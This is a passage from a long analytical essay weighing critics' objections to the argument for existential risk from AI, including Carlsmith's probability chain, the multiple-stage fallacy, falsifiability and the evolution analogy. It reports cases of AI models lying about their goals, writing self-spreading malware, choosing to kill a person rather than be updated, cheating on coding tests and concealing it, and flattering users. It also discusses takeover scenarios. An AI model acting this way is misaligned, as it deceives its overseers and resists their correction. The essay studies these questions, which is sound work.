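Critics have motives too, and the accusation that money has shaped someone's opinion about AI comes up most often in disputes about Barnett's company, Mechanize. In 2025 its founders published an essay arguing that all work would inevitably be automated and that people should want this to happen sooner. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who has written about humanity gradually losing power to AI, responded in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that this was the kind of thinking "you get when smart people do evil things". He suggested that when people stake their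 careers, fortunes and status on making human labour worthless, their minds will work hard not to see that there was a choice.

Another forum user replied that the founders had held similar views well before they started the company. Kulveit then cited a 2023 comment in which Barnett described AI systems gradually taking over nearly all work, people handing them power, and the systems' values drifting until they stop listening to humans. Barnett called this "somewhat likely" and "very bad", and said he wasn't sure what to do about it. He added that it might not happen, because people could use AI to foresee the danger and prevent it. Kulveit thought it telling that the 2025 essay left such possibilities out.

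Barnett agreed that his views had changed but said Kulveit had exaggerated the change. In another comment from 2023, he had written that a peaceful AI takeover would be good. He said he had worded the gloomier comment badly, and that he objects mainly to AI systems seizing power by force and much less to people handing it over through law and trade. He considers a violent takeover unlikely and thinks faster progress in medicine could save billions of lives.

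The second comment from 2023 rules out the simplest version of the accusation, that the company came first and the opinions followed. Barnett's plans could still have made him more certain later. That would explain the shift Kulveit noticed, but so would two years of thinking about the subject. The founders' beliefs may well have led them to start the business. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks they are wrong about how far off AGI is and how easy its problems will be to solve, but that, given those beliefs, their decision to start the company seemed "highly overdetermined".

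Barnett has also said that if he were reasoning from self-interest, he could have kept quiet. One answer is that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, and that people will give up a good deal to keep thinking well of themselves. That may be true, but it makes the accusation almost impossible to disprove, since it would fit whether he spoke or kept quiet.

People can say much the same of the other side. MIRI depends on donors who are worried about AI, and would probably lose many of them if Yudkowsky announced that the danger was small. His defenders reply that he could earn a good living elsewhere, while the founders of a successful Mechanize would become extremely rich. Yudkowsky has said that he once received a gift of cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. The incentives at Mechanize look larger, which is a reason to give less weight to its founders'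 bare opinion that AI will be fine. But a reader who knows enough about genomes and gradient descent to check the founders' argument about them does not need to discount it in this way.

Biased search also affects critics' arguments. AI companies and their investors have a lot of money and strong reasons to want a convincing argument that AI poses little danger. If one appears, it should count for somewhat less because so many people were looking for it. If the best argument that so many well-paid people can find is still weak, that is some evidence that the danger is real.

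## The objection that the reasoning is too speculative

Former effective altruists and rationalists who call the case for AI risk speculative can mean that it needs too many uncertain steps, that nobody has data to support the probabilities, or that it multiplies a tiny chance by enormous stakes. These objections need separate replies. Showing that Carlsmith's probability estimates are guesses doesn't show that they are too high, and a critic who raises the third objection could accept all of his estimates.

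### Six uncertain steps

If a conclusion requires several things to be true, it can be unlikely even when each of them is more likely than not. The six premises form a chain of this kind. Carlsmith reached his original 5 per cent by multiplying these figures:

| Premise | Figure | Chance that all premises so far hold | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable, planning systems become possible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
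| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised programs may do the work instead |
| 3. Much harder to make them safe than superficially attractive | 40% | 21% | Training may remove most of the power-seeking that people can observe |
| 4. Some seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller failures may give warning |
| 5. This grows until humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 5.4% | Society may still contain the damage |
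| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems might create a good future |

Cutting each probability by a fifth lowers the product to about 1.3 per cent, and raising each by a fifth, with the last capped at 100 per cent, increases it to about 13.5 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether their probability for premise 3 should be 32, 40 or 48 per cent, yet similar uncertainty about every premise makes the highest result about ten times the lowest.

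Carlsmith ran a similar test with low and high values for each premise and got results from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he raised the total to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, he gave no new figures for the separate premises. The increase need not reflect a large change of mind, since raising each figure by an eighth nearly doubles the product.

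Short chains of reasoning can be just as unstable. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

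Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate is fragile, but that doesn't make it too high. Multiplying the probabilities of his six premises already accounts for the number of steps, so a critic who lowers the total because there are six is counting them twice. To justify a lower estimate, the critic needs a reason to think that a particular premise is less likely than Carlsmith supposed. Without one, the complaint applies to all six premises and only widens the range of reasonable answers. A wider range can even raise the figure someone should act on. For example, a person who thinks that 1, 5 and 40 per cent are equally good estimates should act on their average, about 15 per cent.

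Defenders of the AI risk argument also reply that estimates built from many steps tend to come out too low. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 described six "stages of doom" for Donald Trump's campaign and gave him a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him 75 per cent. *Multiple stage fallacy*, which discusses the same case, allows that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance, but the more likely mistake was Silver's implication that after passing four stages, Trump would have at best an even chance at each of the other two, or 25 per cent for both. Passing the first four would have shown that he was a stronger candidate than expected.

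The same mistake could affect an estimate of AI risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that premises 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80 per cent chance of being true if it is hard and a 20 per cent chance if it is easy. Each premise then has a probability of 50 per cent, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. But the probability that all three are true is 26 per cent, because someone who learns that premise 3 is true should become more confident that alignment is hard, and therefore more confident in premises 4 and 5.

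Carlsmith tried to allow for this. He says premise 4 becomes much more likely once he assumes premises 2 and 3, and that by premise 5 "things are looking dire". He gives premises 4 and 5 probabilities of 65 and 40 per cent, and whether those are high enough is a matter of judgement.

People are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Yudkowsky argued that someone with this reluctance can drive the probability of anything towards zero by dividing it into enough stages. Ten steps that are each 95 per cent likely, given the ones before, have a 60 per cent chance of all being true, but a cautious person who gives each one 80 per cent gets 11 per cent. Carlsmith also raises this problem, and to check for it he rewrote his argument with three premises. He gave them 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again comes to about 5 per cent. He admits the check is weak, because he was used to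 thinking in terms of the original six.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares gave the premises of the three-premise version probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, for a combined probability of 77 per cent. He disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about the second and third premises. His figure is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the premise about when capable AI arrives, 2.7 times for the difficulty of alignment, and nearly five times for whether misaligned systems would go on to disempower humanity.

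That last difference reflects what Soares thinks intelligence alone can achieve. He expects that a system that can reason deeply enough could design, for example, tiny machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Carlsmith replied that it is harder to describe how AI could take over without such technology, engineered diseases or almost unlimited hacking. Dividing the argument into steps has made this disagreement easy to find but hasn't settled it.

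Soares thought even 77 per cent was probably too low, partly because catastrophe could happen without all three premises being true, for instance if someone released a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith agrees that his total is, strictly speaking, a lower bound, but he would add only a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to Carlsmith's framing, which asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. The reviewer would prefer to ask what it takes to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Each added step then lowers the estimated chance of safety instead of the chance of catastrophe. If lasting safety needed six things to go right, each with a probability of 90 per cent, humanity would have only a 53 per cent chance of reaching it. A commenter on *Draft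 report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made a similar point more bluntly, saying that a 5 per cent chance of disaster by 2070 means 95 per cent confidence that there will be none, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence".

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing routes to disaster has its own bias. Ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give a 40 per cent chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. But routes to an AI takeover are unlikely to be independent. If AI systems never become capable of long-term planning, most of the routes are ruled out at once.

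Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended multi-step estimates after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman says he wanted cryonics to work, chose the probability at which he would sign up before building the model, and would have signed up if the result had been high enough. He thinks such models are useful when there is little else to go on, because they make people think through the steps. Someone who guesses the total directly relies on the same steps without showing them.

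### Probabilities without data

One EA Forum writer spent about a decade convinced that AI was the greatest threat to humanity, having adopted the rationalist and effective altruist picture "almost by default". The physicist David Deutsch's philosophy of knowledge changed the writer's mind. The writer describes giving up the belief but not leaving a community, so it is unclear whether the writer is a former member.

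Part of the writer's case is an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper:

1. What AI will be able to do depends on knowledge that nobody has yet.
2. New knowledge comes from new explanations, which people invent and cannot derive from existing data. Darwin, for example, did not derive evolution from measurements of beaks.
3. Anyone who could predict an explanation would already have it, so it would not be a future discovery.
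4. Nobody can therefore predict the growth of knowledge, and forecasts of AI progress are prophecy, however mathematical they look.

The third step is plausible, but the conclusion is much broader. We can't write down a proof that nobody has found, yet we can have a reasonable opinion about whether mathematicians will find one within fifty years. Similarly, researchers who bet early that larger AI systems would perform better predicted a result without knowing how the systems would produce it.

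The writer also forecasts that AI will not cause long-term unemployment, that strong AGI will not "sneak up on us", and that the future will probably be richer and safer. These forecasts depend on future knowledge too, so if Popper's argument rules out Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate, it also rules them out, along with any confidence that researchers will solve alignment in time. Taken alone, Popper's argument widens the uncertainty about premises 1, 3 and 5 and gives no reason to expect a good outcome.

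Two of the writer's other claims would lower the estimate if true. One is that AGI needs a philosophical breakthrough in understanding how people create explanations, and that making present systems larger will not supply it. This claim is about how far off human-level AI is, so it affects premise 1. The other is that moral progress follows from intellectual progress, so a mind that surpassed ours at physics would also understand why murder is wrong. That would make premises 4 and 5 less likely, and perhaps premise 6 too, because such a mind might use its power well.

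Carlsmith thinks the idea that intelligent minds will converge on the right values is a poor reason for optimism. He points out that a program designed to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it gets smarter. Likewise, an AI could understand what people mean by "wrong" without that knowledge changing its goals. He finds other reasons for convergence, such as the advantages of cooperation, harder to assess, but notes that intelligent humans have committed many atrocities.

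The writer's view of AGI could also support the argument for risk. The writer thinks a real AGI would be a person, and that confining or coercing it would be the most reliable way to make it an enemy. But companies will probably try to control whatever they build. If so, this view is a reason to think premise 4 *more* likely.

A simpler version of the objection is that we have records of asteroid impacts and pandemics, but none of AI systems disempowering a species. Beard and colleagues reviewed dozens of published estimates of existential hazards. They found that 45 per cent of the sources, including all those on AI, relied at least partly on someone's subjective opinion. They rated individual opinion low to medium for rigour and very low for its handling of uncertainty.

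Good forecasters can't easily fill the gap. People known for predicting political events well earned that reputation on questions that resolve soon, and Beard and colleagues report that their accuracy falls significantly beyond twelve months. Surveying more experts helps only if their errors are largely independent, which is doubtful in a small field whose members know one another. Combining the answers is also difficult, because the result depends on the method. Suppose three experts give the arrival of superintelligence probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 per cent, and extinction, if it arrives, probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives 25 per cent, but multiplying each expert's own probabilities gives 9, 25 and 9 per cent, which have a median of 9.

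Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a critique that does not come from a former member, objects to any single figure for the probability of doom. Estimates range from Marc Andreessen's 0 per cent to Yudkowsky's 95 or more. The essay uses an argument by the philosopher Alan Hájek that before we can give a one-off event a probability, we have to decide what kind of event it is. Extinction caused by AI could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or a transition in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different number. The economist Frank Knight separated risk, where we can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where we understand the situation too poorly to do so. According to the essay, a figure for doom presents uncertainty as if it were risk. (It also argues that nothing we could observe would show such a figure to be wrong, a complaint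 that needs separate treatment.)

Data is scarcer for some premises than for others. Records of AI progress and commercial demand bear on premises 1 and 2, and the boat-racing agent that Hadshar describes offers a little evidence about premise 3. Nobody has comparable observations for premise 5, the step from a very costly accident to the end of human control. Premise 6 is mostly a value judgement, so more data would not settle it.

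The usual reply is that people have to decide what to do about AI whether or not they have good numbers. Carlsmith says our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no explicit forecast. If a government rejects a safety law because it thinks the danger is too small to justify the law, it has made a rough estimate of that danger, even if it never writes one down.

JWS fairly answers a careless version of this reply by pointing out that a bad model can be worse than no model, because it lends false authority to a decision. JWS's example is *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that people used to justify austerity in Europe until critics found that a spreadsheet error had left several countries out of an average. The Cosmos essay adds that governments already prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability for the next one. They can fund several approaches,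 prefer cheap, reversible measures, and demand observable results before spending more.

Those are sensible ways to act under uncertainty, but someone still has to decide how much to spend. How precisely they need to estimate the risk depends on how much the measure would sacrifice. Suppose, for simplicity, that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, and count nobody else. A research programme whose money could otherwise save 80,000 lives would be worth funding if it lowered the risk by more than a thousandth of a percentage point. A long halt to AI development that led to 400 million deaths by delaying medicine would have to lower the risk by more than five points. If the initial risk is anywhere between 1 and 40 per cent, the research could lower it by enough, though someone would have to show that it works. The halt could not do so if the initial risk is 1 per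 cent, but might well if it is 40. Lack of data is therefore a stronger objection to drastic measures than to modest ones, and it applies equally to confident claims that halting AI would be a mistake.

Beard and colleagues think people still need numbers to set priorities and compare risks. They recommend better ways of getting them, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous estimates with reasons, read a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own. They also describe how David Manheim questioned infectious disease specialists who doubted that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. When he asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and what such a disease would have to be like, they reached a reasonable degree of consensus. One still thought it impossible, but now gave the reason that public health authorities would always respond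 well enough.

### Small chances and vast stakes

The objection to expected-value reasoning is mainly about what people should do. An action's expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Longtermists have used it to argue for reducing existential risk, and critics think the argument proves too much:

1. The best action is the one with the highest expected value.
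2. The future could contain so many people that extinction would be vastly worse than any loss to those alive now.
3. So even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than a large and certain benefit today.
4. Nobody can verify a minute reduction, so almost any project can claim to provide one.

The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion lives in return. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected benefit is a million lives, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. Many people take this as a reason to distrust the calculation.

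The forum writer who "grew apart" from effective altruism had similar doubts, though they were partly about the movement's character. The writer thought a movement "loses its soul" if it keeps accepting lower probabilities in exchange for greater possible impact.

Defenders reply that many people who worry about AI put the risk at several per cent or more, which is not a tiny probability. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10 to 20 per cent, and the Cosmos essay gives the average among surveyed AI researchers as about 14 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of losing everyone now alive is enough to justify concern, without counting a quadrillion future people.

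This reply addresses the size of the danger, but one person's effect on it may still be tiny. Suppose 10,000 people working on AI safety together lower the risk by one percentage point. Each person's equal share is a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, which would save 8,000 lives on average if eight billion are at stake. Voters also have a small chance of changing a large outcome, and few people think that voting is like paying the mugger. The doubtful assumption is that the whole group lowers the risk by a point, or at all.

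JWS takes that doubt further, and thinks "cluelessness" defeats most practical cases for longtermism. Cluelessness here means having no idea whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad overall. Safety research might prevent a disaster, or it might make AI systems more useful and so speed up a dangerous race. If nobody can say which effect is larger, multiplying by the size of the future only magnifies both. The problem is less severe for someone who cares mainly about the next twenty years, but it remains, because a race could do its damage within that time. The objection doesn't change the probability of any of the six premises.

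JWS also cites a result from the philosopher David Thorstad that pessimism about risk weakens the case for longtermism, because the more dangerous someone thinks every century is, the less value they should see in making one century safer. Suppose humanity has the same chance *r* of going extinct in every century, and each century it survives has value *v*. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r*, because humanity can expect to last 1/*r* centuries. If *r* is 20 per cent, that is five centuries, and lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century. If *r* is 1 per cent, the same reduction is worth a whole century.

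Longtermists can avoid this result by arguing that the danger is temporary. If humanity survives this century and the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent per century, it can expect to last about 10,000 centuries, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds about 100 centuries to its expected future. Well-aligned AI might reduce the risk that much. But JWS points out that many people working on AI risk are very pessimistic about alignment, and asks why the longtermists among them don't give their money to malaria charities instead.

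They can partly answer this, because even a 10 per cent chance that survival leads to lasting safety would make one percentage point worth about ten centuries. But that 10 per cent is another guess about the distant future, and the result depends heavily on it. JWS accepts that the argument doesn't apply to people who aren't impartial longtermists, including those who fear AI mainly because it might kill people alive today.

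JWS also has a moral objection, which applies whatever the level of AI risk. As a virtue ethicist, JWS thinks morality is about doing right rather than producing the best total outcome, and compares effective altruism to Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the universe into paperclips, because each takes a fixed definition of the good and maximises it. Someone who agrees may accept Carlsmith's 5 per cent as roughly right and still refuse to sacrifice present obligations for a small improvement in humanity's prospects.

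## The objection that the theory cannot be tested

Some critics call the argument for AI risk speculative because it lacks data. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their November 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Barnett and colleagues make the stronger complaint that no data could ever count against the argument. Barnett still calls himself an effective altruist, so the paper is a borderline example of criticism by former members.

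People who have clearly left effective altruism or the rationalist community don't seem to have made this objection at length, and the writers who come closest are hard to classify. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks one of the main reasons for expecting AI systems to deceive their developers, but there is no sign that Nora Belrose has left either community. The researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, thinks the alignment field's foundations include "fundamentally confused ideas". He has also said he won't miss LessWrong, which may amount to leaving the rationalist community, but his main complaint is that particular arguments are invalid.

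Goertzel, who wrote *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, was head of research at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) in the early 2000s. He left on friendly terms after he and Yudkowsky failed to reconcile their views. He accepts that nobody can rule out extinction, but objects that the institute moved from "might" to "almost certainly" without a good argument. Barnett's complaint is similar, but Goertzel seems to have been a colleague who disagreed all along rather than a believer who changed his mind.

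### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim. In the words that Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes, it concerns a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". A superintelligence is an AI that is smarter than people at everything. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them and do not design them part by part, so nobody knows in detail what drives their behaviour.
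2. Training rewards good behaviour, but many different sets of drives would produce the same good behaviour during training.
3. The drives a system ends up with will therefore match what its developers wanted only loosely, and only in familiar conditions.
4. A much more capable system will have options it never had in training, and its drives will then lead it somewhere else.
5. A superintelligence with such drives would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own ends, and people would be unable to stop it.
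6. Engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to do this, so the methods have to work the first time that failure would be fatal.

The main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and for most of prehistory human desires served this purpose fairly well. Then people invented birth control, and birth rates fell sharply.

The first four steps are a much more confident version of Carlsmith's premise 3, which he gave a 40 per cent probability. Yudkowsky and Soares think it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will be aligned with ours, however its developers train it.

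Barnett and colleagues complain that the book supports this with parables. In the chapter that explains why AI will be misaligned, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary AI called Mink, but found almost no empirical research. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K.'s point-by-point reply on LessWrong, calls the metaphors "an unfortunate quirk" that makes the arguments less persuasive but no less relevant. That seems fair, because all six steps can be stated without a parable, though doing so doesn't supply the missing evidence.

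### Human faults or alien drives

The nearest thing to a body of evidence is a page in the book's online supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, which lists six cases of bad behaviour by AI systems. An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, lied about its goals, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a hypothetical scenario constructed by Anthropic, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than be updated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places harder to spot. Grok, from the company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and several chatbots encouraged users'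 delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should expect such cases if AI systems have alien drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all these faults are human. People blackmail, cheat, flatter and hate, and Hitler was a real person. The cases therefore fit a theory of human-like drives better than a theory of alien ones. Such behaviour is also rare in conversations with chatbots. Barnett and colleagues also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour making people more intelligent, should for consistency accept superintelligent AI if its morals resemble ours.

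The supplement lists more than these six cases. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also describes models that drift into gibberish when they talk to one another, and a model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. Barnett and his co-authors answer the part about jailbreaks, which are inputs that people design to make a model break its rules. They say we have no reason to expect anyone to choose a superintelligence's inputs in that way, but this doesn't explain the gibberish or the walled-in players. S.K. adds that GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals, and that almost no ordinary person would start playing Hitler because of an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

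We would also expect a system trained on human writing to show human-sounding faults, whatever drives its behavior. On another page of the supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a model's personas to masks and say the machinery that chooses between them is what matters. Although the antisemitism of "MechaHitler" is a human trait, a model can switch to that persona and back with an ease that isn't human.

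Carlsmith doubts the alien premise for a different reason. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he points out that developers begin by training models on an enormous amount of human writing, so a model probably has quite human-like concepts of honesty and helpfulness from an early stage. A model could understand honesty without caring about it, as a competent fraudster does, but training at least wouldn't have to create the concept.

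The risk could still be high even if Barnett and his colleagues are right that the faults are human. One reader wrote under the EA Forum copy of their essay that a single superintelligent human would also be likely to cause disaster, probably for selfish reasons. S.K. thought that if AI systems had human drives, aligning them could be no easier than preventing the Germans from supporting the Nazis. Yarrow Bouchard, who once ran a university effective altruism group and had encouraged someone to share the essay on the forum, answered that this is a new argument. Bouchard reasoned that Yudkowsky and Soares's own case depends on alien preferences, so someone who drops that premise should admit to having abandoned their argument.

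Bouchard is right about the book, but Carlsmith's six premises don't mention alien motives and require only that a system seek power in ways its developers did not intend. A very capable AI system that used blackmail would meet that requirement even if its reasons were humanlike. The six cases slightly strengthen premise 3, because in each one a company with strong commercial reasons to avoid the behaviour had failed to prevent it. They give much less support to the book's claim that good preferences are vanishingly unlikely.

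### The colleague's cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that millions of good cases every day count for much against the theory, though they might be expected to if a handful of bad ones supports it. They argue that because developers train a chatbot until it says it is friendly, its saying so reveals little about what is going on inside. They also write that many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and that most of these would end badly if a powerful AI pursued them hard. On another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice.

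Barnett and colleagues answer with an analogy. Someone who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous or may be plotting to poison everyone, and many possible motives are not generous. But without specific evidence of a plot, nobody should take the idea seriously. They think the same applies to the suggestion that today's AI systems are hiding hostile motives. If friendly and hostile behaviour both fit the theory, they argue, the theory predicts nothing.

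The analogy leaves out why we trust the colleague, which is that we have met thousands of people and know that very few are poisoners. We have no such record for minds much more capable than ours. The colleague also hasn't been through a process that rejected every version of her that failed to seem generous. A job interview is a closer comparison, since an employer learns little from a candidate's politeness but a lot from rudeness. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore give more weight to bad behaviour than to good without being inconsistent.

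But they have to give good behaviour some weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests of a new model have a 90 per cent chance of finding serious misbehaviour if AI drives are alien, and a 60 per cent chance if they are basically decent. Finding misbehaviour should multiply the odds of alien drives by one and a half. Finding none should divide the odds by four, because a clean result has a 10 per cent chance if the drives are alien and a 40 per cent chance if they are decent. If seeing something would make you more confident, not seeing it must make you less so, a rule rationalists call conservation of expected evidence. Anyone who cites the six cases as evidence for the theory has to accept that a long run of clean tests would have counted against it.

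"Most possible goals" may also be a poor guide to the goals that training produces. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of a counting argument: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. Belrose and Pope attack this kind of reasoning. Goertzel agrees that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people, but developers will start from human data and human purposes rather than draw one at random.

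Defenders reply that many different sets of values would still fit the same training data. Critics of arguments that count possible goals point out that, by similar reasoning, neural networks should memorise their examples, since there are vastly more ways to memorise them than to learn the real pattern. Yet the networks usually learn the pattern. Defenders answer that researchers had to find the techniques that made this work, and could fail many times before they did. Counting possible goals gives a reason for concern when we know nothing about how training selects among them, but the count matters less as we learn more about that process.

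### Falsifiable compared with what?

A theory is usually considered falsifiable if some observation could contradict it. The book's claim that a superintelligence would kill us seems to do poorly by that standard, because only observing a superintelligence that leaves us alive would refute it, and nobody can safely make that observation in advance.

Some defenders say falsifiability is a relation between two theories, because a test is useful only if the theories predict different results. Pessimists predicted that AI would become far more general and capable, and would start to act as an agent. This put them at odds with people who thought human-level AI was impossible or centuries away. A critic who also expects very capable agents, but thinks they will turn out well, will make much the same predictions as the pessimist for years, so during that time the critic's theory is no easier to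 test than the pessimist's.

The optimists' theory also makes few distinctive predictions. If the theory is that developers will make AI safe by trial and error, as they did with cars and planes, then it fits a next model that behaves well, and also one that behaves badly, since developers will have found a fault to correct. Only a fault that nobody can correct would clearly refute the theory, and by then the refutation would be useless. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum post responding to the essay, whose writer leans towards optimism, concedes that sceptics have no single argument either, and concludes that much of anyone's estimate is "just their prior".

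The relation is not perfectly symmetrical, however. An eruption tomorrow would refute someone who says a volcano will never erupt, but a quiet year can't refute a geologist who predicts that it will erupt one day. Each quiet year is still weak evidence against the geologist. Suppose you think it equally likely that the volcano is extinct and that it has a 5 per cent chance of erupting each year. After ten quiet years, your confidence that it could still erupt should have fallen from 50 to about 37 per cent. Years without an AI catastrophe are weaker evidence than quiet years are in the volcano example, because the catastrophe predicted in the book comes only once AI is much more capable.

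Yudkowsky has answered that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it hasn't decayed after an hour is about one in a billion billion. Similarly, we can't predict a strong chess program's moves, but we know it will beat us. Barnett has objected that the chess comparison assumes that humanity and AI are players in a game only one can win, that the AI wants to win, and that we know what winning means.

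Both examples also depend on earlier tests, since physicists have watched many atoms decay and chess programs have won many games. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years should be able to say where it will be next month, even if she can't tell us its colour. Critics can reasonably ask Yudkowsky and Soares for predictions of that sort, which follow from their theory but not from others, without expecting them to predict everything about AI before the catastrophe they foresee.

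Their record on such predictions is disputed. Barnett and colleagues say that the two men did not anticipate language models or expect systems this capable to be so easy to make friendly, and then claimed that their theory had been compatible with the result all along. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, calls them "persistently unable to update their priors". Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile review, notes that Yudkowsky once expected his own team to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". That prediction was testable and it failed, but it was about when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

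Yudkowsky's institute has a better record on some broad claims. Its first blog post, in 2007, implied that an AI without a body could earn money and charm people. These claims have held up, but they were hard to disprove, because one model's failure to charm people would not have shown that no AI could.

The institute may also get credit that belongs to others. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that researchers knew about specification gaming before Yudkowsky wrote about friendly AI. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to drive forwards and backwards along a straight stretch. So correctly expecting modern systems to exploit badly chosen rewards doesn't show special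 insight into superintelligence.

One argument does raise a difficulty for Yudkowsky and his colleagues, who appear to have become more confident in their theory over the years. If evidence made them more confident, contrary evidence should have made them less confident, and the theory was testable. If no evidence can count for or against the theory until superintelligence arrives, no event so far can justify the added confidence. New arguments could justify it, but then the case for the theory depends on those arguments and not on events.

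A claim that nobody can test yet may still be true, but we should be suspicious when someone holds it with near certainty. Barnett's complaint was originally about such confidence. In an earlier forum discussion, he put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 per cent, while several people at MIRI put it above 80 per cent. His upper limit is compatible with Carlsmith's estimates of 5 and over 10 per cent. The objection therefore does little to weaken the argument that catastrophe is a serious possibility. It does not make any of Carlsmith's premises less likely, but it removes a reason for raising their probabilities close to 100 per cent.

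### Evolution as a guide to training

Barnett and colleagues argue that gradient descent, by adjusting every parameter, gives developers closer control than evolution had. This argument is different because it bears directly on premise 3. They compare evolution to designing a program that then trains a network. The designer has only loose control over what the network learns, so it is unsurprising that evolution produced humans who use birth control.

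They think a better analogy for gradient descent is learning during a person's lifetime, which also changes the connections that produce behaviour. Children who grow up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. They conclude that in that case you do get what you train for.

A commenter on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay answered that being able to change every parameter doesn't mean knowing how to change them. Developers choose a fairly simple measure of error and a standard rule for reducing it, and the program then adjusts the parameters. Instructions that short would easily fit in a genome. DNA also specifies how the brain grows and learns, and those instructions may be more elaborate than anything developers write. On this view, evolution had at least as much control as developers have today and still didn't make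 people care about having as many descendants as possible.

The commenter is right about the rule but leaves out the training data. Developers choose that data, which answers to reward and which failures to train against next, and they can make these choices again every few months. Evolution had no goal regarding birth control and could not add examples of it. Commercial success is also some evidence for Barnett's side, since customers would not pay for systems that developers could barely steer. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because premise 3 already assumes that dangerous systems would be attractive to deploy.

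The lending example has a similar weakness. It shows that training can instil an opinion, but the worry is whether an AI will still act on that opinion when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, or when it can safely ignore it. S.K. points out that people who grow up in cultures that condemn sex outside marriage often have it anyway. Children are also born with many traits in common with their parents, including a wish for approval, and an AI may not have these traits.

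If evolution is a poor model of AI training, then birth control is no longer good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training will fail, but that doesn't show that training will succeed. Two networks with different aims can still behave identically throughout training. Finding out whether real training favours the aims that developers want requires experiments on AI systems, not analogies with evolution or child-rearing.

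### One try or many

The essay's last main argument concerns trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares say there is a "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and an "after", when it could do both. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only during the "before", but those ideas have to work on the first try in the "after".

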